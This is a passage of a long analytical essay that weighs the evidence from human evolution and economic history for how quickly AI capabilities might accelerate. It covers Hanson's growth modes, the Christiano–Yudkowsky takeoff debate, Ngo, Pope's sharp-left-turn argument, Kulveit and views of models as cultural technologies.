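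The last common explanation is slow accumulation. In *The sapient paradox*, a book review, the psychologist Merlin Donald (2009) suggests that the delay looks less strange if we count the boats, paintings and tools that people made during it. Inventions that help people think may have built up until they reached a tipping point. Renfrew gives examples of how one idea made another possible. Settled farmers had fields, houses and herds to claim, which encouraged ideas of property and inheritance. Trade led people in the Indus Valley to make standard stone weights, and coins appeared in the Aegean in the sixth century BC.

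These three explanations are fairly compatible. People may have needed both a stable climate and a large stock of earlier inventions before they could farm. The climate can't explain industry, which came more than 11,000 years after the climate stabilized. None of the explanations requires a late improvement in the brain.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, had earlier tried to describe this whole history with one equation. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world product, the value of everything people produce, back to 2 million BC. It divides this history into a few "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson combined the output of an old mode, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, using the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the switch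 between modes sharper, and an *a* near zero spreads it over a long time.

The May 2000 revision of the paper gives two versions that fit the data almost equally well. The first uses this formula with three modes, and the second adds up four:

| Mode | Doubling time with three modes | Doubling time with four modes |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
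| Unnamed | – | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Hanson prefers the three-mode version, in which the switch to farming was sharp (*a* = 2.4) and the switch to industry very gradual (*a* = 0.094). He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas industry also made farming more productive. A single smoothly accelerating curve fitted much worse, with an average error of 10 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent, though a worse fit was likely because it had fewer numbers to adjust. That curve also reached infinity in 2004.

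The model uses 54 data points, and only two are older than 10,000 BC. One is a population of 10,000 about 2 million years ago, inferred from genetics. The other is a population of half a million sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered as 750,000 BC. He adapted a series by DeLong, who had calculated prehistoric output from population, so he had no separate evidence of that output. Other long-run series offer little independent support, since What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that they draw on many of the same old population estimates.

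The doubling time for hunting depends almost entirely on that first data point. Growing from 10,000 people to 6 million takes about nine doublings. Spread over 2 million years, that is one every 217,000 years, close to Hanson's figure. But DeLong's course page starts with 10,000 foragers only 75,000 years ago, so each doubling would take about 7,000 years, roughly a thirtieth as long. Part of the difference may come from who is counted in the 10,000, since the ancestors of everyone alive today could have been a small share of the hominins living at the time.

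The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is no more reliable, because the world economy has never sustained that pace. In the three-mode version, industry doesn't catch up with farming until 2020. When two modes are equal, the formula makes output grow at the average of their rates, so it implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. World output actually takes about twice as long to double.

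Hanson also estimated how fast a further mode would grow. Each mode in his list doubles between about 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before, so another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He noted that this estimate is remarkably precise. It relies on three jumps, and the first compares two very different things, the growth of animal brains over 550 million years and the growth of an economy. The model does show that growth sped up enormously at least twice, which would remain true under almost any revision of the data, but it doesn't show that a third speed-up is due.

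### Technology or a threshold?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power matters more than intelligence when judging the effects of AI. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate, which makes them "superintelligent" by comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but think that people can keep it from turning its capabilities into power and will use it to extend their own abilities, as they have used earlier tools. In slides for a talk on the same theme, Narayanan compares AI with the internet, which took a few decades to change most office work.

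The sapient paradox is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim. But the claim covers only the difference between early and modern humans, not the difference between humans and chimpanzees. It also doesn't imply that power from technology must grow slowly. Industry transformed the world in about eight generations without any change in human biology, and the pace depended on how quickly people could invent things, build them and persuade others to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that AI won't speed up those steps.

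Yudkowsky and Soares take the long quiet period as a warning. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare people who want to wait for clearer signs of danger to someone who watches early hominids making fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. By then, very little of the time between making fire and reaching the moon would be left. They also give the example of a bacterial colony that doubles every hour, takes a day or two to become visible, and then covers its dish within hours.

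The bacteria example is a good argument for acting early, but it is poor evidence for a threshold because the growth rate never changes. The bacteria cover about 3 per cent of the dish five hours before it is full. Steady exponential growth looks like a threshold to anyone who notices only large amounts, because both appear as a long quiet period followed by a rapid rise. In human history, the growth rate did rise, first with farming and again with industry. Those are the best candidates for thresholds in the history of human power, and both came long after the brain had reached its present size.

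About 2,000 generations passed between humans' spread out of Africa and the first farms, so a patient observer would have had plenty of warning that humans were becoming powerful, though the giant marsupials had much less.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Different measures of human power rise at very different times. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (ArchaeoGLOBE Project, 2019) combined the knowledge of more than 250 archaeologists and concluded that foragers, farmers and herders had largely transformed the planet by 3,000 years ago. Energy consumption gives a much later date. *Changing NPP consumption patterns in the Holocene* looks at how much of the energy that plants store each year goes to people and to animals. The extinction of large animals may have freed 2.2 to 5.3 per cent of that energy worldwide, which people eventually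 took over, and by 1850 people had begun to consume more than wild mammals did.

| Measure | When the main change came |
|---|---|
| Techniques used in stone toolmaking | After about 600,000 years ago, with little change in the last 12,000 |
| Geographic range | From about 60,000 years ago |
| Transformation of land | Largely complete by 3,000 years ago |
| Plant energy consumed | Overtook wild mammals by 1850 |
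| Number of people | Nearly nine-tenths of the increase since 1800 |

Anyone judging humans by energy would have thought them less powerful than wild mammals until the age of railways. The extinctions were a much earlier sign that humans were becoming dangerous, but they don't appear on a graph of population or output.

How sudden the growth looks depends as much on the graph's scale as on what it measures. On an ordinary graph of population, the line runs along the bottom for hundreds of thousands of years and then shoots up, because even 6 million foragers are less than 0.1 per cent of today's 8 billion people. On a logarithmic graph, where each doubling takes up the same height, the growth from 10,000 to 6 million foragers covers nearly half the climb. The population doubled about seven more times with farming, reaching about a billion by 1800, and has doubled three times since with industry.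 Hanson's graph also compresses time by plotting years before 2050 on a logarithmic scale, so recent decades get as much room as whole ice ages. He acknowledges that 2050 is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

The change to farming was gradual on the scale of a human lifetime, although Hanson's model treats it as sharp. With a doubling time of 909 years, a population grows by about 2 per cent in a 25-year generation.

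## Was natural selection favouring the abilities that made humans powerful?

Humans owe most of their power to farming, science and industry, and nobody practised any of these while the human brain was evolving to its present size. Natural selection therefore can't have favoured people for being good at physics. It favoured whatever helped hominins survive and raise children, and the ability to build steam engines was a by-product.

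Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) bases its reply to the threshold argument on this mismatch. If selection produced our most powerful abilities more or less by accident, the rise of humans may be better evidence about natural selection than about intelligence.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano thinks that people can nearly always build a poor version of a machine before they can build a good one. He also thinks that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, so the effects of AI should build up gradually. Chimpanzees are an awkward case for him. Their brains are in many ways slightly worse versions of ours, yet they have had almost none of our effect on the world. His answer goes roughly like this:

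1. Chimpanzees gain little from making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so selection has hardly favoured these abilities in them.
2. Easy ways of improving a neglected ability can go unused for a long time. Simple changes to a chimpanzee might therefore make it much better at technology or culture.
3. The skills that pay off change as a species and its surroundings change. Once these abilities began to pay off in the human lineage, they could improve quickly.
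4. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they will adopt easy improvements as they find them.
5. Weaker but useful AI systems should therefore come before extremely powerful ones.

Astral Codex Ten compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump could happen only if the chief executive had ignored profit for years, which few AI companies do.

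Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection didn't favour culture from the start, even though culture eventually helped humans to multiply enormously. First, benefits to somebody's great-grandchildren can't make a skill spread now. Second, selection acts mostly on differences between individuals, whereas knowledge mostly helps groups. If a hunter invents a better trap and all 50 members of the band copy it, everyone eats better, but the inventor has no advantage over the others.

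Christiano concludes that the human case is weak evidence either way, and he puts a limit on how much it should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the chance that changes in selection would have produced a human-style leap even if intelligence has no threshold. Seeing the leap can multiply the odds of a threshold by at most 1/*p*. Someone who initially gave a threshold a 20 per cent chance should raise that to at most 33 per cent if *p* is one-half, or 71 per cent if *p* is one-tenth.

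The reply therefore depends on *p* being large, and *p* is hard to estimate from one case. Yudkowsky objects that theories that explain away awkward evidence often deserve a low probability to begin with.

### Could a chimpanzee-sized brain have been humanlike?

AI Impacts gives much the same reply. It says selection favoured the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and doubts that humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins were. Population estimates fit that doubt, since even the highest put the population just before farming at about 20 million, after nearly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*.

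AI Impacts infers that selection for humanlike success could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and abilities that were "humanlike but somewhat worse". *Homo naledi* might be a rough example, if it buried its dead. Without such a case, the inference remains an untested prediction, because nobody can run the experiment.

The group also listed three questions whose answers could make the threshold argument compelling. One is whether individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and whether selection could have favoured those abilities, perhaps indirectly. Copying is the best candidate, because children far outdid chimpanzees at it in the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, and a hominin who could learn a useful skill by watching would often have benefited directly. Selection probably did favour copying for much of human evolution, so Christiano's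 argument is weakest for an ability like this.

Sharing innovations clearly explains more of the difference between people today and people 100,000 years ago than individual ability does. It is harder to say how much each contributed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

The third question is how brain size relates to intelligence. People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and AI Impacts notes that modest differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in the ability to devise new theories in physics. But when Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015, they found a weak correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. This gives little reason to expect a great leap from a slightly larger brain, though differences between species may not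 follow the same pattern as differences between people.

### When did selection change?

Christiano's argument requires selection to have changed at some point in the human lineage, and brain growth suggests when. Brain tissue uses so much energy that selection is unlikely to have kept enlarging the brain unless better thinking helped survival or reproduction in some way. Gingerich estimates that sustained growth began about 2 million years ago, or roughly 80,000 generations.

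A reply posted under *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* (2018), an essay criticising Christiano, suggests ignoring everything before natural selection began favouring the abilities that made humans powerful. Progress since then could have been continuous, and fast only by evolutionary standards. The fossils fit this fairly well, since brain size rose in small steps, but stone tools fit it less well because they barely became more complex for over a million years after brains started to grow.

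A change in selection also can't explain the late surge in human power that came with farming and industry. Christiano can say that selection never favoured science, but he still has to accept that brains shaped by other tasks turned out to be very good at it.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky relies most on this last fact. In his September 2021 commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, which opens the transcript published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that chimpanzees achieve so little because their minds aren't general. Building the first nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal's ancestors were ever selected for each of these skills separately. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and they turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering too.

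He then argues that since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and humans gained so many abilities so quickly, some small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it far more general. AI developers might come across something similar. In his view, no intermediate creatures had 95 per cent of human generality and a tenth of our impact, because minds don't work that way. No other primate, for example, can drive a car with only ten times a human's accident rate.

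Yudkowsky partly agrees with Christiano. He says that because evolution wasn't selecting for generality in either humans or chimpanzees, we should expect the path to look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for it. But he accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because *Takeoff speeds* shows that AI development differs from evolution and then treats smooth progress as the default. Yudkowsky wants a model of how investment in a mind turns into ability, and an explanation of how that relationship changes when people do the selecting.

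This is a fair criticism, but Yudkowsky's own inference has a similar gap. Nobody knows how many genetic changes separate human minds from chimpanzee minds, or how many of them happened close together in time. Chimpanzees are also a poor example of a nearly human mind, since many hominins were much closer to us. Neanderthals may well have had 95 per cent of our generality, and 100,000 years ago their tools were about as complex as those of *H. sapiens*. No hominin then had the knowledge that humans have accumulated in the 100,000 years since.

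### Cheetahs and investors

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about evolution again that November. Yudkowsky said that the rise of humans looked on its face much more like his picture of AI than Christiano's, because one lineage won everything. Christiano agreed that the winner took over that completely, but pointed out that companies can hire thousands of people and pool huge sums of money, and that nothing like this happened in evolution.

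Yudkowsky then tried to show that better foresight wouldn't have helped. He imagined that brains produce a substance called G, and that a species needs a lot of it before it can outdo specialised animals. As recently as a thousand years ago, humans couldn't travel as fast as a cheetah runs. An investor who wanted faster cheetahs would therefore have worked on muscles and tendons, and seen no reason to copy humans until very late. By analogy, the kind of AI that eventually matters most might attract little investment because it isn't yet the best at anything profitable.

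The example depends heavily on the choice of running as the ability to invest in. An investor in hunting would probably have noticed humans tens of thousands of years earlier, when Australia was losing its giant marsupials. AI developers are also less like the cheetah investor than Yudkowsky suggests, since many of them invest in generality itself. He had said so in September, when he named OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as attempts at generality.

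Christiano objected that the analogy omits the factor he considers most important. A mediocre AI could help people do AI research, whereas no partly intelligent animal could help natural selection design a better cheetah. He expects this help to be enormously valuable years before any AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AIs could replace the designers, the world would be about to end or would have ended already. This disagreement was about AI itself, and evolution provided little evidence for either side.

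Christiano also claimed that human brains control bodies so well that an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body would beat an ordinary elephant even without tools, though he admitted he was a little nervous about putting the idea to zoologists. If he is right, the cheetah investor could have found a use for better brains quite early.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was persuaded that the comparison with chimpanzees shouldn't be given much weight. He noticed that Yudkowsky wanted to move away from analogies but kept returning to this one.

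### Could developers overlook something just as important?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He divided it into two questions: whether simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He put the chance of a "yes" at 50 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second. If the argument requires a "yes" to both and the two are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of working. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought these questions covered a small part of what matters.

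On the first question, he considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He called his probabilities for them very rough.

| Main reason other animals lack these skills | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human thinking and social abilities | 40 per cent | Usefulness could rise abruptly as supporting abilities improve |
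| Selection didn't directly favour the skills | 45 per cent | Christiano's reply may be right |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15 per cent | Developers might add important skills quickly once others are in place |

The first explanation relies on the finding that small gains in copying accuracy can make skills last much longer. Ngo adds that culture may also become more useful in larger groups.

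For the second explanation, Ngo notes that a speaker needs a listener. Listeners also have to worry about lies, and speakers have to worry about whether anyone will return the favour. Yet many animals behave altruistically despite similar problems, often by helping relatives first, so he finds it odd that early forms of culture didn't spread the same way. He still considers this explanation the most likely, because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years.

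The third explanation is the hardest to judge. Human infants are very good at learning language, but nobody knows how much of that ability depends on skills that evolved earlier for other purposes.

In Boyd and Richerson's model, learning by observation isn't advantageous while it is rare. This combines the first two explanations, so Ngo may have assigned separate probabilities to parts of a single cause.

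Ngo doubts that AI developers are as different from evolution as Christiano thinks. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field lost interest in neural networks, the approach that now dominates it. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could make chimpanzees far more successful. AI researchers can at least study humans, but he thinks this has taught them little about how intelligence works.

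A long oversight matters more if computing power keeps growing. Suppose researchers miss a useful idea for ten years. If ideas and computing power are substitutes, extra hardware makes up for the missing idea and progress stays fairly smooth. If they are complements, the idea has a larger effect when researchers find it, because they have more hardware to apply it with. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from ideas and computing power being substitutes towards their being complements. He also noted that developers understand little of what happens inside their networks, which makes important ideas easier to miss.

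Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo had misunderstood Christiano's argument, which is about what selection favours and depends little on the selector's skill. Even if people were as bad at design as evolution is, Shah would expect gradual progress as long as they kept judging AIs by their usefulness. He compared evolution to a physicist who one day needs abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The physicist's knowledge of algebra would jump suddenly, but not learning it earlier wouldn't have been an oversight, because the goal was to learn physics. Shah added that cleverer designers might cause more jumps, since it took deep insight to build nuclear weapons.

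Ngo answered that culture does eventually help animals reproduce, so one can equally well describe evolution as pursuing reproduction badly. Shah seems to be right about what Christiano meant, but choosing the right target doesn't guarantee smooth progress towards it. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes possible designs as a landscape, where each point is a design and its height is that design's performance. Evolution and the usual methods of training AI both take small steps in the direction of greatest improvement. If the landscape has cliffs, a method that looks for steep slopes may be more likely to find them than a random search. Christiano's view therefore depends on the landscape of usefulness being fairly smooth, which his argument about evolution can't establish.

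### Breeding monkeys for technology

Ngo suggested a thought experiment that comes closer to testing Christiano's claim. Suppose people bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys' progress would not be much smoother than ours was. Shah said it would be, provided that the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence or culture.

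That condition is important because breeders who rewarded only finished technology would have no basis for selection while every monkey scored zero. Rewarding good observers directly would avoid the problem in Boyd and Richerson's model, and the breeders could demonstrate difficult skills so that the monkeys always had something to copy. The breeders would therefore probably get results much faster than natural selection did.

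Breeding experiments support this, up to a point. In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for large or small brains. After only two generations, brain size differed by about 9 per cent between the two groups. The large-brained females did better on a test of telling quantities apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring, which may be why natural selection hadn't already enlarged their brains.

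Faster progress need not be smoother, however. Suppose the monkeys start with 100 innovations per generation, each leading to an average of *R* = 0.90 more in the next, and that breeding raises *R* by 0.01 every generation. These numbers are invented, but they show what steady improvement can look like from outside:

| Generations of breeding | *R* | New innovations per generation |
|---|---|---|
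| 0 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 63 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 107 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 450 |
| 40 | 1.30 | About 4,350 |

A breeder who measured how well the monkeys learned would see steady progress and could predict what was coming, while one who counted inventions would see a decline, a return to the starting point, and then explosive growth. Christiano could fairly reply that there are weak but useful stages in between and that nothing jumps in a single generation. But the warning is much clearer to someone who measures learning, and selecting for the right ability doesn't remove the threshold.

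### What does AI training select for?

Developers can't select for usefulness directly during most of an AI's training. A large language model first learns to predict text, then practises tasks whose results a person or computer can judge, such as writing code that must pass tests. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that measures like these are only stand-ins for intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure directly.

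From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred together the rats that made the fewest errors in a maze, and separately those that made the most. Within about seven generations, the two groups' error scores hardly overlapped. But Tryon had selected only for success in his maze. When L. V. Searle gave the rats' descendants a wider range of tests in 1949, the "bright" rats, bred for few errors, were not consistently better, and some of their advantage seemed to come from temperament and motivation.

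Ngo calls the equivalent problem in AI "capabilities misspecification", where developers end up with abilities that aren't quite the ones they wanted. They might train an AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to other work, as he thinks happened with GPT-3. An important ability could then appear as a by-product, much as science did in humans, and might improve suddenly because nobody had been training for it.

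Christiano accepts that a single AI can change abruptly in this way during training. He doesn't expect the whole field to do so, because developers compare many systems and will start working on a valuable ability once they notice it. Ngo thought this was plausible for the AI of 2020 but might become less so as systems generalised more widely.

Two things support Christiano's view. People write about almost everything they do, so predicting text rewards a much wider range of abilities than Tryon's maze did. In a late-2021 conversation with Ngo, even Yudkowsky called GPT-3's pattern-learning some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. People can also make up for what an AI lacks. Ngo himself points out that an animal has to do everything it needs to survive, whereas an AI that does half a job well can be valuable if a person does the other half. The usefulness of AI may therefore grow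 more smoothly than its abilities.

Developers are most likely to miss abilities that take a long time to judge or that help only in groups. It can take years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, so an AI can't get much practice at choosing one. Tests that give each AI a problem to solve alone don't reward it for explaining a discovery well enough for other AIs to build on.

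## Does AI already have the inherited knowledge that early humans lacked?

If humans became powerful by learning to pass on knowledge, AI may have had the equivalent leap at the start of its training, when it learned from human writing. Vinding made this point briefly, and others have since developed it in more detail. They have had more trouble with the part of the argument about human history than with the part about AI.

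### What culture saved

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope begins by noting that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Its brain goes through a vast number of small learning steps in a lifetime, but only its genes reach the next generation. However much its members learn, the species takes roughly one step per generation, when natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes.

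Human culture preserves some of that learning. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning steps per second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 1.2 billion steps per person. If only 1 in 10,000 of those steps reaches later generations, each generation still passes on the equivalent of more than 100,000 steps, compared with one from natural selection. He concludes that culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes.

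On this account, brains improved smoothly throughout, but the improvement didn't matter much while each generation's learning disappeared. Once people could pass on even a little of it, their knowledge grew far faster than evolution had ever improved anything.

The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, and the answer depends directly on it. At one in a billion, culture would hardly be faster than genes. Much of what people learn also isn't new, as when a child learns to make a handaxe as well as her parents do. During the long handaxe plateau, each generation must have added close to nothing. Pope's arithmetic shows how fast culture can go when transmission works well, but it can't describe the Stone Age.

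### Why AI training has no such loss

To copy evolution, a developer would have to train millions of small networks from scratch and then delete them, keeping only a slight adjustment to the starting settings for the next batch. Nobody builds AI this way, because it would waste nearly all the computing power. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large network, and what it learns stays in its parameters.

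Researchers have tried methods that nest one learning process inside another. Pope cites one method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power for the inner process as for the outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. He therefore doubts that AI research has an unused resource close in size to the billionfold one that evolution left unused.

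Developers usually train each new model from scratch, discarding some of the work that went into earlier ones. Pope argues that reusing this work would help only a little, because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. For example, if each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined used about 11 per cent as much as the newest one.

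Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars blow up because its managers fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to worry about fires, but they can learn nothing about that risk from this company. Similarly, he argues, if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then evolution is no evidence of how fast AI will develop.

Pope also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that some small addition to the brain made human minds so general. Pope thinks people became general by widening what each generation could learn from, including through science. On this view, an AI should become suddenly more general only if its training data does. But this can't be the whole explanation for humans, because the chimpanzee Gua never learned to talk even though the Kelloggs raised her with their son.

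Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs came to do most AI research, or if they gathered new training data themselves, for instance by running biology experiments. But he expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did.

### A full library from the start

The cultural intelligence hypothesis leads to a similar conclusion. Chimpanzees are in much the same trap that Boyd and Richerson modelled, in which good learners have too little to learn. Once human ancestors escaped it, their skills and knowledge could grow together, which is why the change was so large.

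Unlike early humans, language models have had a huge store of human culture to learn from since the beginning, through the internet, so training has always rewarded them for using it. The store also stays roughly the same size until AIs start adding a lot to it. On this view, a model's ability to use culture should improve under fairly constant training pressure, without the runaway growth that humans had. This is close to Christiano's argument about selection, with cultural learning as the ability that had not been strongly selected for.

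The argument can hold even if parts of the hypothesis are false. Human toddlers may be better than apes at more than social learning, but chimpanzees would still have had no large store of accumulated knowledge to learn from.

A full library could also make a leap bigger. The first hominins who could learn well from others had very little to learn, whereas an AI that suddenly got better at using what it had read would have everything people have published. Suppose that using a piece of knowledge takes a chain of steps, and that one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success then depends on how reliable each step is:

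| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent | Almost zero |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

A system whose accuracy per step rose from 95 to 99 per cent would go from nearly always failing at 100-step problems to solving more than a third of them. This is a real threshold for problems of that length. But people have written about problems of every length, so the overall gain would probably be gradual, with easier knowledge becoming usable first. The gain would look sudden mainly to someone who cared about one kind of problem.

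### A wider channel or a new kind of search?

Jan Kulveit, who argues that *R* rose above 1 in human culture, thinks Pope has the history wrong. Animals already had many ways to pass on more than their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, a mother's hormones affect her offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Evolution has produced such mechanisms repeatedly because they are so useful. Kulveit finds it suspicious that such an enormous gain was available for so long and that only one lineage exploited it.

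Kulveit's main evidence that animals could have passed on more information comes from mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in some parts of the monkey cortex, and he thinks they could carry a great deal of information from parent to offspring. This argument is weak because a neuron that responds to an action doesn't necessarily help the monkey copy it, and apes did very badly at copying when Herrmann and colleagues compared them with children.

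Kulveit's more interesting alternative is that culture may have been a second evolutionary search, in which ideas vary, spread and compete much as genes do. It runs across many brains at once and continues when one of them dies. This search found fire, symbolic language and trade, which made it worthwhile to pass on more knowledge. The human talent for absorbing knowledge could then be largely a result of thousands of generations of living with culture. Kulveit compares this to the way chihuahuas came to differ from wolves, which people explain by domestication rather than by loyalty that their wild ancestors had but didn't use.

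To show why the difference matters, he imagines a world in which anyone who exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50 per cent. The string holds only as much information as 128 coin tosses, so our ancestors could easily have had the capacity to pass it on. They could still have lacked the spell, because there are more than 10^38 possible strings and getting 127 bits right does nothing. Once somebody stumbled on the right string, the spell would spread quickly, going from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 23 generations, or less than 600 years.

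If the human leap was like this, measuring how much information each generation passed on wouldn't have predicted it. The same could be true of AI. Developers can plot how much data and computing power their models use, but a missing piece of "code" wouldn't show up on either graph. Kulveit gives the example of a telephone line, whose wires can carry much more than a voice call uses. Plugging in a modem at each end uses the rest without changing the wires. Symbolic language might have done something similar for brains.

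The spell is only a possibility. Nothing in the archaeological record looks like a single discovery that changed everything within 600 years, though dating errors could hide one. It's also hard to think of a real idea that is worthless until the last bit is right. Pope's argument begins with "if we understand" the human leap, and Kulveit's stronger objection is that we don't, because nobody knows whether culture was more like a wider channel or more like a spell.

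Pope replied that the other channels don't matter because they were already saturated. A young beaver benefits from its parents' dam, but its own dam will be no better than theirs. Such channels give every generation the same advantage over what genes alone would provide, while the advantage from human culture grows because culture can carry more each time. Pope said he wasn't trying to explain why humans in particular managed this. His main claim was that this growth in culture released a one-time surplus of learning, and that AI training has no surplus of comparable size.

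The handaxe plateau fits the idea of saturation quite well, but Kulveit doubts that the channels were full. He thinks it more likely that passing on more wasn't worthwhile. He also complains that Pope's explanation has become so general that it is hard to refute, and that it no longer has clear implications for AI. Pope seems right that animal traditions rarely build on themselves, but he concedes that some threshold separates them from human culture, and he leaves its cause open. That makes it hard to be sure the cause is absent from AI.

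Kulveit also doubts that AI avoids large losses of knowledge of its own. When he wrote, someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, but the explanation would be lost when they opened a new conversation, because the model retained only what it learned in training. Developers can recover some of what is lost by training later models on records of conversations, which is a little like culture. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, made a related objection to Pope about whether AIs could keep learning by themselves.

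### Does an explained leap still count as evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, argues that Pope's conclusion doesn't follow even if the history is right. Forecasters routinely compare new situations with old ones, and the causes are never quite the same. If they had to discard every comparison whose cause they understood but couldn't find in the new case, they would have almost none left. He also argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely have counted that as evidence against a sudden leap in AI, so the actual history must count at least slightly in favour of one.

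Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but the evidence may be weak. Christiano's limit depends on *p*, the chance that a human-style leap would have happened even if intelligence has no threshold. Pope in effect says that *p* is 1, because evolution was so wasteful that a leap was bound to come once culture could accumulate. Suppose someone gives his explanation a 50 per cent chance, and thinks that if it is wrong, a leap without a threshold had a 10 per cent chance. Then *p* is 0.55. If they first gave a threshold a 20 per cent chance, the human leap should raise this to at most 31 per cent. Evolution is therefore still relevant to someone who is unsure about Pope's explanation, but it isn't a strong argument for a threshold.

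Mowshowitz also thinks a similar leap in AI would require less than Pope claims. Pope says that a developer would have to build an inner learning process deliberately, give it billions of times more power than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz sees no reason why the process would have to be deliberate or the ratio in the billions. He also thinks the two routes to fast takeoff that Pope leaves open are much like human culture, because in both, AIs improve what later AIs learn from. Pope accepts some resemblance, so he and Mowshowitz mostly disagree about how big the jump would be.

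### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are a new way for people to use what other people know, and belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They reject the view, shared by Pope and his critics, that an AI is something like a mind that learns. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on letters written by thousands of earlier applicants. The models also depend on tens of thousands of people who rate their answers, and on users who know what to ask.

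Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the article, explains the idea further in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). People pass on every technology through culture, but a cultural technology, such as printing, changes how they pass things on. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored up. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks language models provide intellect, and that worrying about them running out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

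If this is right, it is a mistake to ask when a language model will cross the threshold between ape and human, because the model is like a library, and adding books to a library doesn't make it able to read. Farrell and colleagues say that scaling won't turn these models into intelligent agents. They still expect large effects, just as print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They also accept that an artificial system could in principle explore the world and revise its beliefs as people do, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so.

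In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) develop the social side of the idea. They describe models as "coarse-grainings", summaries that, like a price or a census category, leave out most of the detail. Developers train a model to do well on average, so it tends to do worse in rare or new situations, and it may give no sign that it is in one. Farrell and Shalizi say that the Singularity, the moment when AI is supposed to transform human life, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They add that they aren't trying to predict the future, so the essay is better read as an objection to how people talk about AI than as a forecast of gradual progress.

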